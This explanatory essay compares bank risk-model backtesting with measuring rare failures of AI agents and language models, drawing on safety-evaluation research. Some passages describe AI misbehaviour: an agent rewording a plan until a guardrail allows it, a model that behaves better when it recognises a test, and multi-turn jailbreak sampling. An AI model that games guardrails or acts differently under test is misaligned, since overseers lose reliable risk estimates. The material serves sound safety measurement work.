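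Acerbi and Szekely consider elicitability beside the point. A scoring formula helps a bank choose between models, whereas a supervisor has to decide whether one particular model is acceptable. They propose three tests for this purpose, one of which needs only the forecast and the size of each loss beyond VaR:

Z = 1 − (1/(T × α)) × Σ(loss/expected shortfall)

Here T is the number of days, α is 2.5%, and the sum covers the days on which the loss exceeded the 97.5% VaR. Z averages zero if the forecasts are right. For most distributions, it then falls below −0.7 by chance about 5% of the time and below −1.8 about once in 10,000 times. Suppose a bank forecasts an expected shortfall of $10 million every day and has eight losses beyond VaR in 250 days, with a total of $120 million. Eight such losses are not unusual when the expected number is 6.25, but they averaged $15 million instead of $10 million,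 so Z is 1 − 12/6.25, or −0.92.

In one of Acerbi and Szekely's simulations, true losses were 22% larger than the model implied. One of their tests detected the error 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the Basel test at the same false alarm rate. In another simulation, the model was nearly normal, while the true distribution had the same variance but much heavier tails. Both tests detected this error only about 12% of the time. Another of their tests detected it 49% of the time, but it requires the bank to store its whole predicted distribution every day.

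Acerbi and Szekely later conceded, in *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017), that expected shortfall is not backtestable in a strict sense, since any test of it also depends on the stated VaR. They offer an approximate test in which an error in the VaR has a small effect in a known direction. They also prove that the number of exceptions is not enough to determine how far a VaR is from the true value. If losses exceed a 99% VaR on 3% of days, the correct VaR could be slightly higher or ten times as high.

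### What the current rules test

Although capital now depends on expected shortfall, supervisors still backtest VaR. For the bank as a whole, the Basel Committee has kept the 250 days, the 99% level and the boundaries between the zones. The bank must now leave out fees and commissions. It counts exceptions for both its actual and its hypothetical results and reports the higher number. A day with missing data counts as an exception.

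Each trading desk is also tested separately, and it loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in a year. These limits are generous. The error table in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* implies that a desk whose 99% model actually has 97% coverage has a 96% chance of staying within the limit of 12.

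The desk must also compare the daily profit or loss calculated by its risk model with the figure from the bank's full pricing system. If the correlation is below 0.7, the desk has to use the standard formula. This test is meant to catch risks that the model leaves out, as UBS's model left out risks in its super senior tranches. It might have shown little at UBS while the prices of those tranches were steady.

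### An agent that understates its risk tenfold

Suppose an AI agent claims a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious failure on each task, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Its user lets it do 250 tasks and rejects the claim if two or more of them fail. If the claim were true, the user would wrongly reject it only about 3% of the time. At the true chance of 1 in 100, there is an 8.1% chance of no failures and a 20.5% chance of exactly one, so the user misses the error 29% of the time.

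This test is reasonably good, but the user can reject the claim only after two serious failures. If the claimed rate of serious failure is one in a million and the true rate is one in 100,000, the same test requires 250,000 tasks. One agent doing 100 tasks a day would need almost seven years to complete them.

| Claimed chance of failure | True chance | Tasks | Failures needed to reject | False alarms | Misses |
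|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 250 | 2 | 3% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 8,000 | 14 | 3% | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 250,000 | 2 | 3% | 29% |

Smaller errors are also much harder to find. If the agent understates its risk by a factor of two instead of ten, the user needs 8,000 tasks for a test of similar quality and should expect about 16 serious failures during it. A record with no failures can still put an upper limit on the risk, but showing that a probability is very small takes just as many tasks.

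### Copies of one model

The Basel error rates assume that an exception on one day does not affect the chance of one on any other day, and the calculation for the agent makes the same assumption about tasks. A developer could complete 250,000 tasks in two and a half days by running a thousand copies of the agent, each doing 100 tasks a day, but copies of one model are likely to violate this assumption.

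Copies of an agent have the same weights and usually the same instructions, so a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. For example, a software update might give live databases the kind of name companies normally use for test databases. Before the update, no copy deletes a live database, and afterwards many do so on the same day.

Suppose again that the agent claims a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the true rate is 1 in 100, and the user rejects the claim after two failures in 250 tasks. How well the test works depends on how the failures are grouped.

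| How the 250 tasks fail | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3% | 29% |
| In 25 groups of ten that fail or succeed together | 2% | 78% |
| All together | 0.1% | 99% |

If all the tasks fail or succeed together, the user has really observed only one case. In practice the dependence will be partial. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two tasks, then n tasks measure the failure rate about as precisely as this number of independent tasks:

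n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between task failures (ρ) is 0.1, 250 tasks provide only about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. Even a ρ of 0.01 reduces the equivalent number to about 72. That is a slight dependence. With a true failure rate of 1%, if one task fails, the chance that another particular task fails rises from 1% to 2%.

Berkowitz and O'Brien's six banks are a milder example. They had different traders and models, and the correlations between their daily results were mostly below 0.2, yet nearly all of their exceptions fell in the same three months. Treating the 3,640 daily results as independent would greatly exaggerate how much evidence they provide about a crisis. Using a different AI model for some of the tasks would help, but perhaps not much, because Kaddour and colleagues found that three companies' models mostly made the same wrong predictions about their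 own success.

A better test spreads the tasks over different customers, software and months, and counts both the failures and their separate causes. Ten deletions after one software update are weaker evidence about the agent's general failure rate than ten deletions for unrelated reasons, as the Basel Committee recognised for exceptions after a sudden change in markets. But a developer that counts only causes will understate the harm, because all ten customers still lost their data.

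### Near misses and milder failures

A user can test the estimate sooner by counting near misses, which are more common than serious failures. A near miss is an action that would have done serious harm if a person, a guardrail or luck had not prevented it. Suppose human reviewers stop 90% of an agent's destructive commands. An estimated serious failure rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks then implies a destructive command in 1 of every 100 tasks, while a true rate of 1 in 100 implies one in every 10.

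Over 250 tasks, the user should expect between two and three destructive commands if the claim is right and about 25 if it is wrong. If the user rejects the claim after seeing seven or more, they will reject a correct claim 1.4% of the time and almost never miss the error. The reviewers stop about 22 of the 25 commands before they do any harm.

The calculation depends on the 90% figure, which is an estimate. It also assumes that the commands that get past reviewers resemble the ones they stop. Reviewers will easily stop a command that deletes everything, but they may approve one that looks like routine maintenance. If the agent starts to issue more of the second kind, near misses can fall while disasters rise.

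Milder failures are another substitute. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests a bank's VaR at several levels at once. This indirectly tests expected shortfall, which is roughly the average of VaRs at several levels in the tail. An agent could similarly give separate probabilities for losing one customer record, a day's records and the whole database. The user would soon have enough small losses to check the first probability, and perhaps the second.

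A good record on small losses supports an agent's estimate for the largest loss only if small and large losses have similar causes. An agent might lose single records through typing errors but whole databases by confusing two servers. Even when the cause is the same, two estimates can agree on ordinary losses and differ widely on extreme ones, as normal and Student-t curves do. Frequent small failures can show that an agent's estimates are too low, but a lack of small failures is much weaker evidence that its estimate for a disaster is right.

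### Keeping a log of predictions and outcomes

These tests all need a record started before the outcomes were known. For each task, the log needs to include the agent's probability estimate, when the agent gave it, and a definition of the failure it refers to. A specific definition, such as "permanent loss of more than 100 customer records within 30 days", leaves less room for argument than "serious failure", which lets whoever judges the outcome decide later that a bad result wasn't serious.

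The agent's estimates will differ between tasks, so the log has to record each one. If the agent gives 200 tasks a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure and 50 tasks a 1 in 100 chance, the user should expect 0.7 failures in total. With individual estimates, the user can also check whether the tasks the agent rated riskier failed more often, as well as whether its estimates were calibrated. Berkowitz and O'Brien note that they could have learned much more if banks had recorded full forecasts instead of a single VaR level. Similarly, a user could learn much more from an agent that gives probabilities for several kinds of harm instead of only one.

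The log should also record the model's version, instructions, tools and permissions. A new version may fail at a different rate, so a developer can't simply add its tasks to the old version's. Details such as the customer, the software and the date let the developer find groups of failures with a shared cause.

Human intervention can hide an agent's mistakes, much as fee income can hide a bank's trading losses. If a reviewer stops a deletion, the outcome is harmless but reveals little about the agent's judgement. The log can record both what happened and what would have happened without the reviewer, as banks do with their actual and hypothetical results. The developer can run some blocked commands on a disposable copy of the system to find out what they would have done. It should choose these commands at random so that it can estimate how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions.

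Some outcomes will remain unknown, for example because a customer never checks the new database. Leaving these tasks out makes the agent look safer if failures are harder to trace than successes. The Basel rule of counting missing data as an exception removes the temptation to lose bad results, but it can also reject a sound claim. If an agent claims a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1% of outcomes are missing, even a flawless agent would have two or three recorded failures in 250 tasks, enough to reject its claim. The user can instead calculate the failure rate twice, first treating every unknown outcome as a success and then as a failure. If the conclusion changes, someone has to check the databases with unknown outcomes.

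## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure. The agent may still fail sometimes, but a high failure rate would make this record unlikely. If the agent fails each task independently with probability p, the chance of n tasks in a row without a serious failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. To say with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tasks without a serious failure.

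An agent can meet a claimed failure rate of one in a million and still fail a test that requires 3 million tasks without a failure. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about one in 58 million.

### What testing alone can establish

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in aircraft software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a civil aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this requirement still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

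They ask what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer must see a billion hours without a failure before the program has an even chance of lasting a billion more. Anyone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million must have believed nearly the same thing before the test.

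A developer's good track record isn't enough to show that its next system will be reliable. If its methods have produced n systems and all of them proved reliable enough, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being reliable enough too. After ten successes, the eleventh system still has about an 8% chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

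In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a program that should fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers who ran a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the required failure rate. Even if the trend held, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

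Engineers also hoped to reduce failures by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose two fail together once in 100,000 hours, because all three teams misread the same part of the specification. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

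Computers have since made testing much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that their original argument never set a fixed failure rate, such as one in 10,000 uses, below which testing is impossible. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. When a developer can simulate millions of cases, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is right. For example, if an automatic judge misses half of an agent's failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean tasks is 6/n instead of 3/n. The bound would be worthless if the model recognised tests and behaved better in them.

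### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

A developer can test a language model on a million prompts, but people may send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. Two prompts can both get a refusal in testing even though one would draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a trillion. A model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, so researchers can calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer without seeing the model give it.

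They turn each p into a score, ψ, that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which analysts also use to extend VaR into the tail, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against log n:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest test scores, then set n to the number of queries they expect after release. The slope a is negative, so Q(n) rises with n.

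Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries of one kind. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. With natural logarithms, the line through these two points has a = −3.32 and b = −14.3. For 100,000 queries, the line gives a score of −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 10%.

| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
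|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |

Every query in this test had less than a 0.1% chance of success, but the developer should expect the most effective of 100,000 queries to work about 10% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the top scores. If the figure for one query in 1,000 had been 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the forecast would have been about 1%.

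Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

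The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts based on larger tests were more accurate. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The researchers also forecast how often a model given randomly chosen instructions would pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the model favor the bad answer.

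These results cover deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source. The forecast is a single best guess, not an upper or lower bound. It also doesn't cover attackers who change their queries after seeing what fails.

### Oversampling harmful answers

The same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another, but most safety tests sample only one or a few answers per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass their safety training. For each request, they first recorded the single answer a model produces when it always chooses the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers.

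| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one attempt, but they are ten percentage points apart after 10,000.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They built an unsafe version of each model by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They then sampled k answers from the unsafe version and gave each harmful one a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one:

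estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ(original probability/unsafe probability), summed over the harmful answers

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives the same kinds once in ten. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/1,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harm at all. In the researchers' tests, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

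The estimate is right on average, but a single run can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original model gives. For example, the steering might make a model openly helpful to criminals, while most of the original model's harmful answers are written as fiction. A run would then usually miss the fiction, and the rare run that included it would produce an estimate far too high, because that answer would get an enormous weight. The researchers could check their method only for risks large enough to measure by direct sampling, which are about 1 in 10,000 or higher when sampling 10,000 answers.

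Each estimate also applies to a single query, and Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also use extreme value theory to extrapolate from single queries to a whole deployment. The two methods work best together because importance sampling gives better scores for the queries in the test, and extrapolation extends those scores to queries outside it.

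Deliberately provoking failures in an agent can itself be dangerous. A developer can sample a thousand harmful texts and discard them, but should not run an unsafe version of an agent on real databases to measure how often it deletes them.

### Certified bounds

Other researchers use the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, introduced in 1934, which is guaranteed to contain the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. Suppose a system fails x times in n independent trials. The upper end of the interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance. If there are no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the interval splits its 5% chance of error between the two ends.

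*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies this to attacks that stretch over a whole conversation. Its framework, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful goals in cybercrime and in chemical and biological weapons. For each goal, the researchers collected 100 milder questions, such as questions about a historical chemist, and linked those with similar meanings. A program sampled sequences of questions from this network. In one version, it picked questions at random and sometimes added a jailbreak, which is text meant to override a model's safety training. In another, it moved closer to the harmful goal when the model answered and backed off when the model refused. The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each goal and method, and another model judged whether any answer was catastrophic.

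For cybercrime, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 was 72% to 94% with random questions and jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4's was 3% to 21% with that method, but 20% to 47% when the questions adapted to its refusals. A guarantee about one way of sampling conversations is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model and goals. Amazon's Nova Premier had a median interval of 0% to 7% with both methods, which is the best result possible with 50 conversations. A model that fails once in 100 such conversations could easily get the same result as one that fails once in a million.

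These intervals have a lower and an upper end, and they cover conversations with an attacker that the researchers designed, so the intervals don't apply to ordinary users. With 68 goals and four sampling methods, each model has 272 intervals, and at 95% confidence up to 14 of them can be expected to miss the true value.

A guardrail's developer mostly needs an upper bound on the share of attacks the guardrail misses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calculates one using malicious inputs that were not used to write the guardrail's instructions. If a guardrail catches all of 300 such attacks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of attacks drawn from the same source. Real attackers look for attacks that the guardrail misses, so they may succeed more often than this bound suggests.

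*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of harm that doesn't depend on a confidence level. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so all possible answers to a prompt form a tree, with a probability on every branch. If a search finds some branches that lead to harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the total probability of harm. The researchers steer the search towards harmful branches by looking for internal activations that resemble those of known harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker but still valid.

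In one test, the researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling produced roughly 70 to 95 short answers, none of them harmful, which gave an interval for the probability of harm from zero to about 4% or 5%. The tree search proved that this probability was at least 6 in 10 million at one setting of the model's randomness, and at least 4 in 10^19 at another. The true probability could lie anywhere between these lower bounds and about 5%.

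A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe for some purpose, but even a very small one can't show that the model is safe. The proof also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. In this test the judge only checked for three chemical names, and it counted an answer as harmful for naming one of them in a general description.

| Method | What it gives | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trials (3/n) | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Tasks like those in the test |
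| Jones and colleagues | Forecast, no bound | The riskiest of n queries from the same source as the test |
| Angell and colleagues | Estimate, no bound | All answers to one query |
| Wang and colleagues | Lower and upper bounds, 95% confidence | Conversations from a simulated attacker |
| *Risk-certified prompt optimization* | Upper bound at a chosen confidence level | Malicious inputs like those in the test |
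| Nazeri and colleagues | Lower bound, certain if the judge is right | All answers to one prompt |

None of these methods gives an upper bound of one in a million without millions of trials. Extrapolation and importance sampling can reach such small probabilities, but only by adding assumptions about the unsampled part of the tail.

### Why forecasts come out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the extrapolation method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by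 a factor of about 60.

To explain such errors, they split the forecast error into parts. A positive total means that the forecast is too high:

forecast error ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term comes from luck in the test sample. With 1,000 test prompts, the method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 scores higher than the highest in the test. The true figure might be one in 300 or one in 5,000. On average the top prompts are rarer than the method assumes, so it overestimates how fast scores rise, and its forecasts tend to be too high. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and no change to the model can remove it.

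The curvature term appears when the scores don't follow a straight line. If the tail is heavier than the line implies, the highest scores rise above the line and the forecast is too low, while a lighter tail makes the forecast too high. A bank underestimates its tail risk in the same way when it fits a normal curve to returns that follow a Student-t distribution.

The occupancy term appears when users send a rare, risky kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses an odd text format that gets around a model's safety training. A test of 1,000 random prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will have about 20. If the test contains none, the developer fits the line only to ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be too low by any amount.

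This may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. One model wrote all their queries for a substance from a fixed instruction, so the queries varied less than real users' prompts, and a small sample probably contained most of the kinds of query found in a large one. That would leave the rank term, which pushes forecasts up.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

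If scores on common prompts carry no information about scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so the simple formula works. During training, a program repeatedly splits a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, measures the error, and adjusts the model to reduce it.

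A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In an early run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure under study rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a prompt's risk score.

The new method was tested in a game where a small language model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a correction to the forecast each reduced it by a factor of less than 6, as did the two combined. The new method made the worst leaks about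 as unlikely as ordinary safety training did.

In a second test, an agent moved around a grid, and about 0.15% of the grid layouts contained many traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while training the agent directly for higher rewards reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected each forecast for its average error in training, the factors rose to 52 for the method and 26 for direct training.

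The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version meant to change the model as little as possible improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of toxic WildChat prompts and reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2, which cuts a typical error by a bit less than half. In the first attempts on these prompts, both the main method and ordinary safety training had ruined the models' replies because the program checked in the wrong place whether normal behavior was intact.

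Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The score in the password game depends only on the first word of a reply, so a model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after. They have trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on new examples of the kinds of prompt used in training.

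The equivalent in a bank would be for managers to sell the positions whose losses their model can't predict, such as the crash contract in portfolio B, and keep the rest. This is often a sensible way to deal with a poor model, but the managers have to know which positions to sell. Similarly, a developer that trains an AI model to make its tail risk predictable needs examples of the rare, risky prompts in the training set.

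### Inputs that the sample lacks

A bank's short price history, like a developer's small test set, may contain no examples of the rare failures it is used to estimate. Analysts fitted models to 1,000 days of the Swiss franc's exchange rate that included no day when the central bank abandoned its ceiling on the franc, and UBS's five years of data included no national fall in house prices.

Under the 3/n rule, such an absence proves little. If a particular kind of shock doesn't occur in 1,000 trading days, and days are independent, a bank can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once every 333 trading days, or 16 months. A developer that collects a million random prompts and finds none of some risky kind can say with the same confidence that they make up at most 3 in a million. A deployment of ten billion prompts could still include 30,000 of them.

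The developer can collect another million prompts within days, while a bank has to wait four years for another 1,000 trading days. But the developer can learn little from a single week's prompts about a jailbreak that someone invents the week after, or about a tool that the agent doesn't have yet. To cover those, it has to think of new kinds of input and test them. Such tests can reveal how the model fails, but since the developer chose the inputs itself, it can't use the results to estimate how often users will send such inputs.

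## What happens when the estimate decides what is allowed

When a low risk estimate lets a bank hold less capital or lets an agent go ahead, a low estimate becomes valuable even if it is wrong. Someone who picks the option with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick one whose risk is underestimated, even if every estimate is honest. People who gain from a low estimate may also bias it downward. And when many people act on the same estimate, their actions can change the risk itself.

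### Picking the lowest estimate

Suppose an agent can do a job in ten ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, and it estimates each risk separately. On a logarithmic scale, its estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds of them fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and 10^1.54 is about 35, so the lowest estimate will typically be about 1 in 35,000. The agent will rate that method as unusually safe, although all ten are equally risky.

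The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their illustration, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get 0.85 less than the estimate.

A threshold makes the effect worse when the agent can keep looking for an action that passes. The table assumes that every action has a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and that the rule allows only actions with an estimated risk below 1 in 10,000.

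| Actions to choose from | Lowest estimate typically too low by a factor of | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 7 | 40% |
| 10 | 35 | 82% |
| 100 | 320 | over 99.9% |

The same rule that stops a single bad proposal five times out of six will almost never stop an agent that has a hundred of them. The agent doesn't need a hundred different actions, because it can reword one plan until the guardrail allows it. The rewordings will share part of their estimation error, which makes repeated attempts less effective. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the lowest of ten estimates will be about 12 times too low, compared with 35 times if the errors were independent. Any error common to all ten attempts adds to this.

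If one action really is much safer than the rest, the choice depends less on the errors and the curse is weaker. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this case in *The Optimizer's Curse* after finding a mistake in their simulation, but the pattern held. Unfamiliar actions make the curse stronger. If five of the ten actions are routine, with errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and the other five are new to the agent, with errors of one order of magnitude, an unfamiliar action will have the lowest estimate nearly nine times in ten, although the unfamiliar actions are no safer.

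The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average for similar actions. On the logarithmic scale, with μ as that average, τ as the spread of the true risks and σ as the spread of the errors:

corrected estimate = μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − μ)

If the true risks vary around 1 in 1,000 by as much as the errors do, the correction halves the distance to the average on a log scale. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 10,000, which is the middle of the plausible range. The mean probability is higher, about 1 in 2,700, because the high values in the range raise it more than the low values lower it. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the mean probability, an action would need an original estimate of about 1 in 1.4 million.

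This correction works however many actions the agent considered, as long as μ, τ and σ are right. An analyst can estimate them from a record of similar cases, as in the hierarchical Bayesian methods that Smith and Winkler used. Hardly any such record exists for severe harm, but a developer can instead get a fresh estimate of the chosen action from a model whose errors are independent of the first one's. If the agent moves on to its next choice whenever the second estimate is too high to allow the action, though, it will again tend to pick actions whose risk has been underestimated.

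The same curse can affect banks when they choose a model. In a VoxEU article about their comparison of standard methods, Danielsson and colleagues point out that two models can both pass a backtest even though one estimates a portfolio's risk at $1 and the other at $10. A bank can therefore adopt the lower estimate without being dishonest.

### Trading banks that are short of capital

Under the 1996 capital formula, a lower VaR immediately reduces the capital a bank must hold, while the penalty for too many exceptions comes months later, if at all. The reduction is worth most to a bank with little capital. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tests whether such banks report less risk than they have. It uses 497 quarterly records of 99% VaRs and exceptions from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2013.

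They used exceptions because an accurate model should produce about the same number however much risk the bank takes. The researchers found that a bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, when the average was 0.54. This result accounts for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions that affected all of them. They estimate that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

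An innocent explanation for the link between low capital and bad models is that the banks with the worst models may have lost the most money in the crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the Basel green and yellow zones. A bank that expects to stay in the green zone has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank already heading for the yellow zone will face extra scrutiny anyway. The quality of their models should not jump at the boundary, but banks on the yellow side averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 on the green side.

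However, the yellow group had just 24 quarterly records. Exceptions also cluster when a model responds slowly to volatility, so a bank with several recent exceptions would probably have more even if it reported honestly. Low capital went with a larger rise in exceptions in the yellow group than in the green group, which is stronger evidence because a slow model alone doesn't explain it so easily.

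### Different estimates for the same borrower

From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks use their own estimates of default risk to set the capital they held against loans. German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for a while one bank's estimate for a company could affect its capital while another bank's estimate for the same company did not. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such pairs and found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital.

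Losses on those loans were no lower, and the banks charged similar or higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if they had used actual default rates.

The loans that looked safest had the largest relative errors. Where banks put the chance of default below 0.1% a year, their estimates averaged 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. For the riskiest group, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Behn and colleagues attribute this pattern to incentives, because cutting a low estimate saves more capital than cutting a high one by the same amount. Unintentional errors would produce some of the same pattern, since a group of loans chosen for their low estimates will contain many underestimates, but such errors alone would not make the estimates too low in every group.

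Most of the underestimation came from loans the banks made after the new rules began to apply. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans at that point. Staff may have left unfavourable impressions of new borrowers out of the ratings. A winner's curse may also explain it, in which the bank with the most optimistic model offers a borrower the best terms and wins the loan. That bank then accumulates underestimates even if nobody deliberately lowers a figure. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think the interest rates suggest that the banks knew their estimates were too low.

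Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied the default estimates that fifteen banks reported between 2010 and 2013 for large US loans, each made jointly by several banks. A borrower's chance of default doesn't depend on which lender estimates it, yet one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loans and another's averaged 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate.

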